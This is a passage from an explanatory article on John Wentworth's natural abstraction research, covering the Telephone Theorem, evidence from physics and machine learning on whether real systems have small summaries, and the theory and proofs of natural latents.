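*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* contains a lemma that makes this step exact for messages with finitely many possible values. When a quantity computed from one message always equals a quantity computed from the next, Wentworth calls the equality a deterministic constraint. According to the theorem, information can survive indefinitely only if it is carried by deterministic constraints or by constraints that become exact in the limit. Chan, Lang and Jenner give a full proof in *Natural Abstractions*.

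Suppose the original message is a fair coin toss, recorded as a single bit, and each player passes on the wrong value with probability 0.1.

| Steps | Chance that the bit is wrong | Information about the original, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.0001 |

If the message also contains a second bit that every player passes on perfectly, that bit still carries 1 bit of information after 20 steps. By then it is practically all that remains of the message. After only one step, the noisy bit would still have been worth including in a summary.

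In a physical system, the messages are layers that separate one part from another. Wentworth's example is measuring a toaster's temperature from a distance, where each shell of air passes information to the next. Air farther out is cooler, but an observer who knows how temperature falls with distance can correct for this, so no information is lost. Unpredictable air currents do lose information. For a gas in a sealed box, the layers can be snapshots at successive times, and the energy, number of molecules and volume are the same in every snapshot.

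Even for a gas, the theorem gives a small summary only if some information is lost. If the gas were deterministic and reversible, an exact snapshot at any time would determine the exact starting positions, so no information would be lost. The theorem would still be true, but the summary would be the complete state. Wentworth attributes the loss to quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies.

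Information can also survive when no constraint is exact at any finite step. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, with a random error of about 1 centimetre in each, then throws the old one away and repeats the process with each new piece. After 20 rounds, a typical string differs from the original by about 4.5 centimetres. But by then there are about a million strings, and their average length is still within about 1 centimetre of the original. The average changes less with each round because the errors are spread over more strings and nearly cancel. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit works by averaging independent errors in this way. That would closely connect the central limit theorem and the Telephone Theorem, but he had no proof.

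A commenter on the post gave what they called an "uncharitable summary" of the theorem. They said that to predict the original from a later message, it's enough to keep the probabilities that the message implies for the original, which is true almost by definition. The rest of the theorem, in their summary, is that these probabilities eventually stop changing, because the messages can't keep losing information forever. The commenter thought Wentworth wanted to replace the probabilities with something like pressure or an average, but saw no general method for finding such quantities.

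The same reader objected that the theorem covers the wrong direction. It describes what increasingly distant messages reveal about a fixed original message. But a person looking at a nearby tree wants to know what to remember to predict many different distant things, and the theorem doesn't establish that any detail of the tree is safe to forget.

### What the parts look like, given the summary

Knowing which information survives doesn't tell us how the remaining details are distributed. For a piece of wood with many small patches, a list of probabilities for every combination of patch states would grow exponentially with the number of patches. Wentworth hoped to avoid needing such a list by generalising the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, which links short sufficient statistics to the exponential form.

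Suppose the distribution of a system's state $x$ depends on some unknown quantities $\theta$, and is a product of factors that each involve only a small neighbourhood $x_{N(i)}$. If a few numbers computed from $x$ preserve everything it reveals about $\theta$, then under suitable regularity conditions

$$P(x|\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\;\prod_{i\in E}\phi_i(x_{N(i)},\theta)\;\prod_{i\notin E}h_i(x_{N(i)})\;\exp\Big(u(\theta)\cdot\sum_{i\notin E} g_i(x_{N(i)})\Big)$$

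$E$ is a small set of exceptions that the theorem doesn't describe further. Outside $E$, $\theta$ affects the system only through a sum of local terms $g_i$. Temperature affects the molecules of a gas in the same way, through the sum of their separate energies. Such a distribution is far easier to store and calculate with than an arbitrary one.

To apply the theorem to abstractions, Wentworth wanted to replace $\theta$ with a system's redundant information, which he defined as whatever survives when the system's parts are repeatedly resampled, one at a time. Imagine 100 clocks that agree on the hour but whose second hands point in random directions. Someone wipes one clock and resets it using only what the other 99 reveal about it, then does the same with another clock, and continues for a long time. The hour survives because it can always be recovered from the other clocks, but the original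 positions of the second hands are lost.

The plan was to show that, given the redundant information, the low-level details always have the maximum-entropy form. This required that the redundant information consist of only a few numbers, and that the system could still be broken into local factors once that information was fixed. Wentworth's proof of the second requirement turned out to be wrong. *Natural Abstractions* reports that in 2023 he thought the whole statement was 80 percent likely to be false.

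Even a correct proof that only a few quantities survive at a distance would not have been enough to apply the generalised theorem, which requires a short summary of the data and not just a short list of unknown quantities. A system can have the list without the summary, as the two-group town does.

### How much survives, and how far?

Wentworth once described the claim that distant information has a much smaller summary than the full system as "now basically proven", but noted that he hadn't yet dealt with the summary's dimension, meaning how many numbers it takes. Chan and colleagues replied that the small dimension is the whole claim. In the Telephone Theorem, the surviving summary is a probability for every possible original message, and the proof doesn't limit how many numbers that takes. If every player passed on an entire encyclopedia perfectly, the theorem would still hold, and the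 summary would be the encyclopedia. The coin game with 500 closed rooms is a milder case of the same problem.

Wentworth largely accepted this. He replied that he had been overexcited when he made the claim, and that his intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied few dimensions, which he conceded is arguably false in general. He and his critics agree that the hypothesis is mainly a claim about our universe and needs evidence from real systems. The theorems limit the form a long-range summary can take, but they give little reason to expect it to be short.

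The critics' other main objection is that the theorem is about infinitely long chains, whereas useful summaries apply at limited distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, and no trace of it will remain in the very distant future. If the infinite limit is taken literally, the summary would leave out gears and trees along with the motion of their atoms.

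The same thing happens in the game of telephone if the second bit is almost perfectly conserved. Suppose each player gets the second bit wrong once in 1,000 times and the first bit still once in ten. After 20 steps the second bit carries 0.86 bits of information and the first carries 0.0001, so there is an obvious one-bit summary. After 5,000 steps practically nothing remains of either, and in the infinite limit the summary is empty. The useful summary exists only at intermediate distances, and it is obvious only because the two error rates are so different. With 1,000 bits whose error rates were spread evenly between these two, the summary would shrink gradually with distance, with no natural cutoff. Chan and colleagues ask which of these cases the real world resembles, which can't be determined from the existing theorems.

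Wentworth agreed with this objection too and said he had already been working on it for a couple of months. He said he had kept his proofs rough partly because he didn't yet know the right way to handle finite distances and didn't want to formalise the wrong version. He later said the finite case had been harder than he expected.

### What the theory still lacks

*The Plan* states Wentworth's theorem more modestly than he had before: information that travels over a nontrivial time or distance must be *approximately* conserved. His later work on natural latents adds conditions under which a summary captures all of that information. He still lists several gaps in the territory-first programme.

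Engineers and scientists draw almost everything, from electronic circuits to software, as boxes joined by lines, and Wentworth wants to know whether every natural abstraction fits this format and why. A reader suggested that people draw these diagrams only for systems simple enough to suit them. For example, nobody diagrams why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because the reason involves an enormous number of interactions among its molecules and the diagram would be impossible to follow. If the reader is right, the familiar examples of neat summaries are a biased sample, and having many such examples is weak evidence that most complex systems have neat summaries.

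Another gap is that theorems about amounts of information don't determine what format the information should take, as with the scrambled message. Wentworth wants to know which formats are natural.

The theory also explains little about high-level laws. It might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables for a gas without showing how a change in one affects the others. Wentworth wants general rules for what such laws can look like, and an efficient way to derive them from the behaviour of the parts.

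Finally, a summary should let one generate realistic examples of the low-level details. This is easy for an ideal gas, where one can draw each molecule's velocity separately from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. It is harder for a solid or a liquid, because neighbouring molecules constrain one another even when temperature and density are fixed. Generating a small patch would first require a realistic arrangement of the molecules around its edge, which Wentworth doesn't know how to produce.

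## Do real physical systems have small summaries?

The theorems don't determine the size of the summary, so the evidence has to come from particular systems. Some of the best evidence comes from the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to find which details of a system still matter at larger scales. They repeatedly combine small-scale details, rescale the result so it can be compared with the original, and check how the parameters have changed.

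For example, you can take a long row of independent random numbers from the same distribution, add them in pairs, and divide each sum by √2 to keep the spread the same. Each round multiplies the mean by √2, leaves the variance unchanged, divides the skewness by √2 and halves the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). After 20 rounds, each number combines about a million of the originals. The mean is 1,024 times its original value, the skewness has shrunk by the same factor, and the excess kurtosis is about a million times smaller. Physicists call a parameter relevant if it grows, irrelevant if it shrinks toward zero and marginal if it does neither.

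The method is most useful when the parts influence one another. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that point up or down, with neighbours tending to align. Each round replaces each small block of spins with a single spin and calculates how the new spins must interact to give the same large-scale behaviour. The original model may include interactions between nearest neighbours, second neighbours and so on. But near the critical temperature, where a magnet loses its magnetism, only two combinations of parameters are relevant: the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external magnetic field.

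Because everything else dies out, very different materials behave alike. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) notes that the same statistics describe fluctuations in magnets, in fluids about to boil at their critical point, and in pairs of liquids about to separate. This is strong evidence for Millidge's version of the hypothesis, but it concerns only questions about the distribution. Two numbers determine how common aligned regions of each size are, but not where the regions are in a particular magnet. Near the critical temperature the regions come in all sizes, so a map of them would take many numbers.

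### Sloppy models

Machta and colleagues argued that something similar happens in many models outside physics. They measured how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters, using the Fisher information matrix:

$$g_{\mu\nu} = -\sum_x P_\theta(x)\,\frac{\partial^2 \log P_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta^\mu\,\partial\theta^\nu}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters and $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability of observing $x$. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how much information the observations give about that combination. If one eigenvalue is 10 billion times smaller than another, measuring its combination to the same precision takes 10 billion times as much data. Changing that combination by the same amount also changes the predictions 100,000 times less. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called "stiff" and those with tiny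 ones are called "sloppy".

Their simplest model is a particle on a line that is equally likely to stay put or to hop one, two or three sites in either direction. A second kind of particle never hops exactly two sites and is equally likely to make any of the other five moves. For both kinds, the average move is zero and the variance is 4. After one step, a dozen particles are usually enough to tell which kind they are. After 100 steps, both kinds have spread out into nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites, and telling them apart would take millions of particles. By then, the seven hopping probabilities affect the distribution almost entirely through the drift and the rate of spreading, plus, if the number of particles can change, the rate at which they appear or disappear.

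Machta and colleagues studied an Ising model with 13 parameters on a 64-by-64 grid at the critical temperature, observing fewer and fewer of the spins. The two eigenvalues belonging to the temperature and the magnetic field hardly shrank, while the others kept shrinking. In models of radioactive decay, a neural network and a signalling pathway in cells, each eigenvalue was also smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, and together they spanned many powers of ten.

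In the hopping and Ising models, this hierarchy appears only when the observations are coarse. After a single hop, all seven probabilities are equally easy to measure. Biologists would likewise find no hierarchy if they designed experiments to measure one parameter at a time. Physicists can explain the hierarchy by the gap between the microscopic scale and the scale of observation, but many biological models have no such clear gap.

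A model with few important parameters can still have a complicated state. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's parameters from compressing its states. A weather model's typical behaviour might depend on only a few combinations of its constants, but forecasting tomorrow's weather would still require a detailed description of today's atmosphere. Sloppiness is evidence that laws can be simple at large scales, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular system has a small summary.

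### Wentworth's simulation

Wentworth looked for small summaries of states in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. He generated a network of 50,000 random variables on a flat mesh, each a randomly weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus noise. He then picked two distant patches, of 109 and 129 variables, and calculated the covariance between each variable in one patch and each variable in the other.

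A singular value decomposition splits this table of covariances into separate channels. Each channel links a weighted sum of the variables in one patch to a weighted sum of those in the other, and its singular value measures how strongly the two sums vary together. The summary needs one number for each nonzero singular value. The largest four values were about 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. Wentworth concluded that the summary needed at most seven numbers and probably about three, since rounding errors could account for the rest.

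When a third patch replaced the second, the first singular value was only 13 times the next, but three numbers again seemed to be enough. The two most important quantities in the first patch were nearly the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. This matches the hypothesis's prediction that observers in different places need the same summary. Making the patch larger added variables along its boundary but did not lengthen the summary.

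The same singular values appear in Wentworth's slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, alongside examples about billiards and electronics, but they describe a random network, not a physical object. The network's design also matters, because when Wentworth connected variables at random, so that no two were far apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and often didn't match. The steep fall in the singular values may have little to do with physics. A signal crossing the mesh goes through many random linear steps, and the singular values of a long product of random matrices usually spread apart exponentially.

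Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating small regions as approximately linear. In a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that this had failed. Chaos depends on how trajectories leave a small region and later return, so a local approximation can't show which information the chaos will destroy. He still had no practical way to compute the summaries in a realistic physical simulation.

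### Finding the variables from video

Another approach is to record a real system and measure how many variables a computer needs to predict it. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this with videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame consists of 49,152 numbers, although the state of a simple pendulum is just its angle and angular velocity.

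They trained a neural network to predict the next two frames from the current two, then studied the network's compressed internal description of each pair. If these descriptions lie along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of others inside it, and if they lie on a surface, the number quadruples. The growth rate therefore gives the number of independent variables. A second network then compressed the descriptions to that many numbers.

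Chen and colleagues correctly found four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. But they rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because they knew that positions and velocities come in pairs. *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition* (Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2024) reran the method without this rounding and compared it with the paper's own method, which penalises variables that change abruptly.

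| System | True number of variables | 2021 method, rerun | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Rigid double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Fire | unknown | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The newer method gets the number right for all the pendulums. The correct number for the fire is unknown, and the method's estimate of eight is for a small video of the flame, not the burning gas.

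Neither method finds the variables that physicists use. The 2021 variables do contain the right information, since a small additional network could use them to estimate the single pendulum's angle with an error of about 6 degrees. But they jump suddenly while the pendulum swings smoothly, and Zhang and colleagues found no simple formula connecting them to the angle and angular velocity. Their own variables do have such formulas. For the single pendulum, the first is

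$$z_0 = \big(0.27 - 0.15\sin(\theta+1.48)\big)\sin(2\theta-0.9) - 0.74\sin\theta - 0.26$$

where $\theta$ is the angle. A pair of variables like this can describe the pendulum as completely as the angle and angular velocity do, so accurate prediction alone gives no reason to prefer the physicists' choice.

Researchers can get closer to that choice by building in more knowledge. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LyTimeT*, used correlations to select the most physically meaningful variables their network had learned. *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (2026) recovered the known equation of an oscillator from video, but the method received the external force as a separate input. *Physics from Video* (2026) warns that a good fit doesn't guarantee that the recovered parameters are unique or match the real system.

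A study of liquid crystals shows how much the extra knowledge can matter. Physicists describe these materials with an order parameter, which measures how well the rod-shaped molecules line up, whatever direction they point in. *Representation-Dependent Machine Learning of the Isotropic-Nematic Transition in the Lebwohl-Lasher Model* (2026) trained a network on correct values of the order parameter, and the network learned to predict it accurately from simulated molecules. Methods that received only the raw arrangements had difficulty finding it, because alignment is not the main source of variation in the raw data.

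The physicists' variables aren't always the best ones, either. According to *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025), researchers who simulate molecules have traditionally chosen simple quantities such as bond distances and torsion angles, which are very likely to miss important motions. Machine learning has found more useful variables for a range of these systems. Overall, the system seems to determine the number of variables much more than it determines which variables to use.

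### Where the summary is large

Gases, diffusing particles and magnets support the hypothesis because they have many similar parts whose details average out. Pendulums also support it, because their rigid arms force huge numbers of atoms to move together. The evidence is more mixed for systems with many partly independent motions, such as turbulent fluids.

*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a simple flow, the wake behind a cylinder, with three variables. For turbulence, Cleary and Page (2025), in *Estimating the Reynolds number dependence of the chaotic attractor dimension*, trained neural networks to compress simulated two-dimensional flows. The Reynolds number measures how strong a fluid's motion is relative to its viscosity, and flows with higher values have finer detail. Above a Reynolds number of 40, the number of variables needed grew roughly as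 the cube root of the Reynolds number, so a tenfold increase in the Reynolds number about doubled the number of variables. A known mathematical upper bound on the number of variables grows about twentyfold for the same increase.

This is encouraging, but the reconstruction error rose from about 0.5 percent at a Reynolds number of 40 to 3.5 percent at 400, so the count probably leaves out more detail in more turbulent flows. Also, most natural turbulence is three-dimensional.

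Networks such as brains, ecosystems and social groups are another mixed case. In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) decomposed the connections of 679 real networks into separate patterns. The stable rank, which counts patterns in proportion to their squared strength, was generally below 10 percent of the number of nodes. But 10 percent of the 21,733 nodes in their fruit-fly brain map is still more than 2,000. Stable rank also gives little weight to weak patterns, so one pattern of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1 count as two. The ordinary rank, which counts every pattern equally, was often close to the number of nodes. Whether these networks have small summaries therefore depends on whether the weak patterns matter for the query.

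Glass is a problem for the hypothesis because it doesn't settle into equilibrium as a gas does. When a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement. The density of the glass depends on how fast it cooled, so two pieces at the same temperature and pressure can have different densities. Adding one number for the cooling history to the summary sometimes accounts for the difference, but one number isn't enough after a complicated series of temperature changes.

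Records such as DNA are the clearest counterexample to the idea that only a few numbers survive. In *A multi-million-year natural experiment*, Rivas-González and Tung (2024) compare mammal genomes to the game of telephone. Mutations garble the message, but natural selection tends to remove harmful errors. Over tens or hundreds of millions of years, important DNA letters have tended to survive while others mutated (Ponting 2023, *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*).

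*Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compared the genomes of 240 mammal species and found that about 101 million letters of human DNA, or 3.5 percent of the genome, have changed much less than chance would predict. At two bits per letter, they could hold about 25 megabytes. That is far more than a few parameters but tiny compared with a full description of an animal's atoms, so DNA is compatible with Wentworth's claim that the surviving information is much smaller than the system.

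Books need a summary that keeps growing with the length of the text. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to estimate how much information the two halves of a passage share, in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia. Over thousands of words and word fragments, the shared information grew as a power of the passage's length. In one-dimensional physical systems at a critical point, it grows only logarithmically, so each doubling in length adds the same amount.

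Earlier estimates of the exponent for text ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95. With an exponent of 0.8, a passage a thousand times longer would have about 250 times as much shared information. The summary would grow more slowly than the text, but no fixed number of values would be enough for every length. The same study compared language models that store information about every earlier word with models whose memory has a fixed size. On passages from books, models of similar size performed about equally well near the beginning, but those with fixed memories did worse later on.

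## When must two observers arrive at the same summary?

The neural networks that learned to predict pendulums from video used different variables from those physicists use, though both sets describe the same motion. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point that two theories can agree on every prediction and still have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an observer can be certain that anyone who predicts equally well has the information needed to compute that observer's variables.

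Suppose a host sends two guests invitations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, to the same party. Both give the same day, which is equally likely to be Saturday or Sunday. The host tossed a separate coin for each invitation to choose white or blue paper. Two observers, Alice and Bob, haven't seen either invitation, but they know how the host made them, so they agree on the probability of every possible pair.

Alice and Bob each use a latent variable $\Lambda$ to explain why the invitations are related. Alice's latent is the day. Bob's is the whole first invitation, including its colour. Wentworth and Lorell require both latents to satisfy mediation, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent for anyone who knows the latent:

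$$I(X_1;X_2\,|\,\Lambda) = 0$$

Both latents, the day and the whole first invitation, make the two invitations independent. For someone who knows the day, the colour of one invitation gives no further information about the colour of the other. Someone who knows the whole first invitation has nothing left to learn from it about the second.

Redundancy is the condition that either observable alone determines the latent:

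$$H(\Lambda\,|\,X_1) = H(\Lambda\,|\,X_2) = 0$$

Alice's latent satisfies this too, because each invitation gives the day. Bob's doesn't, because the second invitation leaves the first one's colour unknown. A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. When a condition holds only approximately, the error is the value, in bits, of the quantity that would be zero if it held exactly. The table gives the larger of the two redundancy errors.

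| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| The day | 0 | 0 |
| The first invitation | 0 | 1 |
| Both invitations | 0 | 1 |

### The translation theorem

Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines the day, even without knowing what his latent is. Suppose $R$ is any redundant quantity, meaning that one can compute it from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone. If Bob's latent mediates, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given his latent, and so are any quantities computed from them. In particular, the value of $R$ computed from $X_1$ is independent of the value computed from $X_2$, given his latent. But these values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Bob's latent therefore determines $R$.

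The argument also works approximately. For someone who knows the latent $\Lambda$, the remaining uncertainty about $R$ consists of the part that $X_1$ would remove and the part that it would leave. It would leave at most $H(R\,|\,X_1)$. And since $X_2$ nearly determines $R$, the part that $X_1$ would remove can't be much more than what $X_1$ and $X_2$ still have in common. Adding these up gives

$$H(R\,|\,\Lambda) \;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\,|\,\Lambda) + H(R\,|\,X_1) + H(R\,|\,X_2)$$

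so the uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error.

A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. Because it is redundant, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every redundant quantity, because it mediates, so it is the largest of those. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other and can differ only in their labels, as "Saturday or Sunday" differs from "first or last day of the weekend". *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* applies this to 2,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The bias is the smallest summary of everything in the first 1,000 rolls that helps predict the rest, and the largest piece of information that one can calculate from either half alone.

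The translation theorem follows from this. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use, provided he and Alice make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could always choose $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, because each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent has to be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

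The guarantee holds in only one direction. Bob can work out the day from his latent, but Alice can't work out the colour of the first invitation from hers. Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so his latent isn't wrong, but it contains a detail that doesn't help him predict the second invitation. They must also agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to understand each other should use words for natural latents. They also suggest that a scientist could use the theorem to check whether a concept will survive the next scientific revolution. If the concept is a natural latent of two parts of the world and the old theory predicts those parts correctly, then any new theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the parts are related must contain the concept in some form.

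The theorem does not show that minds will use natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell have only an intuitive argument that they will. A mind that can pass on only a limited amount of information has a reason to prefer the smallest mediator, and one that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track what many inputs have in common. Both reasons favour natural latents where they exist.

### Coins and forecasters

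An invitation that always gives the right day is a special case. In Wentworth and Lorell's main numerical example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. Beforehand, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each batch she records the median, which is simply whether heads or tails came up more often.

The two results nearly always match. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 percent of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. With these coins, each side has a nearly even chance of winning each batch.

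Since the tosses are independent given the bias, the bias mediates exactly. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about which side won. The true limit is half of this, because the first batch determines its own winner without error.

The winner is very nearly redundant, but it is a poor natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the winner accounts for less than one, so the mediation error is about 2.9 bits. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but no finite number of tosses reveals all its digits. Rounding the bias helps by making it easier to recover, but coarser rounding also makes it a worse mediator.

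Some systems have no good compromise. Suppose two weather forecasters each predict rain on half of all days, and they agree on 90 percent of days. Alice uses the first forecaster's prediction as her latent, and Bob uses the second's. Both latents mediate perfectly between the forecasts, and Alice and Bob agree about how often each combination of forecasts occurs. But their latents differ on one day in ten, and knowing one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other.

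Using no latent satisfies redundancy but leaves a mediation error of 0.53 bits, which is all the information the forecasts share. A third observer might believe in a hidden atmospheric state that each forecaster independently reads correctly about 95 percent of the time. That state also mediates exactly, but each forecast leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it. All of these errors are large compared with the 0.53 bits the latent should explain, so no good natural latent exists and the theorem gives none of the observers a useful guarantee.

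Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that, for any pair of observables, the summary can be a copy of one of them or a constant. The largest error therefore never has to exceed the smallest of $I(X_1;X_2)$, $H(X_1|X_2)$ and $H(X_2|X_1)$. This limit is useful when the observables are almost identical or almost independent. The forecasters are close to the worst case for a pair of fair bits, since they are about equally far from being identical and being independent.

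### When does a natural latent exist?

An exact natural latent exists if and only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given some deterministic constraint. As in the Telephone Theorem, a deterministic constraint is a quantity that has the same value whether it is computed from $X_1$ or $X_2$. In the invitations example, this quantity is the day.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, describe what this looks like in a table that gives the probability of each combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$. The table must split into separate blocks, with zeros everywhere else, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ must be independent within each block. The natural latent is the block's label. The table for the invitations has a Saturday block and a Sunday block. The forecasters' table has no zeros, so it is a single block, and the forecasts are not independent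 within it.

A little noise puts some probability outside the blocks, so most interesting natural latents are approximate. Wentworth and Lorell expect the temperature of a gas to be an approximate natural latent. Any moderately large chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and because of chaos, the molecules in well-separated chunks should be nearly independent given the temperature. They offer this as an intuition and don't calculate the errors.

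They expect the same when comparing the starting state and a much later state of any process that keeps some features of its starting state and scrambles the rest. In the coin game with 500 closed rooms, for example, the natural latent is the list of all 500 totals. A natural latent can therefore be arbitrarily long, so observers can agree on a summary that isn't small.

The choice of observables also affects how useful the theorem is. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a biased die. If each roll is a separate observable, their error bound is poor because it grows with the number of observables, and one roll gives very little information about the bias. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other should give a much better bound.

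### Summaries that nobody can recover exactly

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker redundancy condition. Either observable alone had to give as much information about the latent as both together, but it didn't have to determine the latent:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2\,|\,X_1) = I(\Lambda;X_1\,|\,X_2) = 0$$

They call a latent that satisfies both mediation and this condition a stochastic natural latent, and one that satisfies the stricter condition a deterministic natural latent. A reader of their 2025 post illustrated the difference with a bathroom mirror that fogs up and a person who gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If the fog and the goose pimples appear at about the same threshold temperature, someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the person's skin. The temperature is approximately a stochastic natural latent,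 although neither observation reveals its exact value. Whether the temperature is below the threshold is approximately a deterministic natural latent.

Carol's coin is another example. One batch of 1,000 tosses gives her about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second batch adds only about half a bit. Longer batches don't reduce this half-bit error, because doubling the data always adds about half a bit. But a longer batch gives her more information, so the error is a smaller fraction of it.

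Stochastic latents give a weaker translation guarantee. In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell could show only that Alice's latent adds no information about the observables once Bob's is known. They conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable errors. Without errors, this is easy to prove, because the block label always serves as a deterministic natural latent. In *$500 bounty problem* (April 2025), they offered a reward for a proof of the approximate case.

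By August they had their own proof. It first replaces the latent with a random guess based on one observable, such as a temperature drawn at random from those that fit the mirror. It then adjusts this new latent until none of the three errors can be reduced without increasing another. Finally, it merges all values that imply the same probabilities for the mirror. In the example, this would leave roughly two values, "cold enough for fog" and "too warm for fog".

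The mistake was in the step that replaces the latent with a guess. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell had argued that this step makes the redundancy error at most nine times larger. Their proof shrank all the errors toward zero to replace the KL divergence with a simpler measure of distance. But the replacement is accurate only if the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1, and the shrinking doesn't ensure this. For example, shrinking probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.0002 and 0.0001 makes their difference tiny, but one is still twice the other.

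Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the flaw after about 20 hours of working through the proof. In their first counterexample, the error was more than ten times the original, and later counterexamples showed that the increase has no limit. Wentworth and Lorell soon estimated a probability of over 80 percent that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. Lorell (2025) then showed that the resampling step works for a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the original conjecture remained open.

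The conjecture itself still looked true. In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that in all their searches, the best deterministic latent had a total error at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. The searches covered only observables with two or three possible values. The forecasters example comes close to this ratio. One noisy variable matches the forecasts 95 percent of the time when they agree and is a coin toss when they disagree. Its three errors add up to 0.27 bits, compared with 0.47 for the best deterministic latent.

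Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, finally announced a proof in August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that there is a constant $C$ such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic function $\Gamma$ of the observables satisfies

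$$I(X_1;X_2|\Gamma) + H(\Gamma|X_1) + H(\Gamma|X_2) \;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1)\,\big]$$

for every latent $\Lambda$. The left side is the total error of the deterministic latent and the right side is $C$ times that of the stochastic one. Lorell's value for $C$ was 1,771. Further computer-checked proofs soon lowered it to 698 and then to 96, and another showed that it can't be below 1.948. One reader also extended the result to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

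A constant of 96 is still too large for most practical purposes. Guaranteeing a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits requires a stochastic latent with a total error of about 0.001 bits. For the forecasters, the bound guarantees only that some deterministic latent has a total error below 26 bits, although the two forecasts together contain less than 1.5 bits. The proof for 96 is also so unwieldy that Lorell didn't attempt to explain it in prose. The searches suggest that the true constant is close to 2, but nobody has proved this.

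The theorem limits only the total error. There isn't always a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and keeps its redundancy errors within a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. A comment on Lorell's post, written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, gives a counterexample that applies to the forecasters. In it, a variable repeats the first forecast on one day in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is 0.0047 bits, and it mediates very slightly better than a constant does. Any deterministic variable that mediates this well has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as much. Making the variable blank more often increases this ratio without limit.

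The flaw doesn't affect the translation theorem, which is about deterministic latents and has a proof that doesn't use resampling. When Wentworth and Lorell rewrote their paper around deterministic latents, they believed they had already shown that this lost no generality. The flaw put that in doubt, and the new proof mostly restores it, apart from the large constant. The new result could also help with finding natural latents in data. Stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for, because one only has to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

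### Condensation

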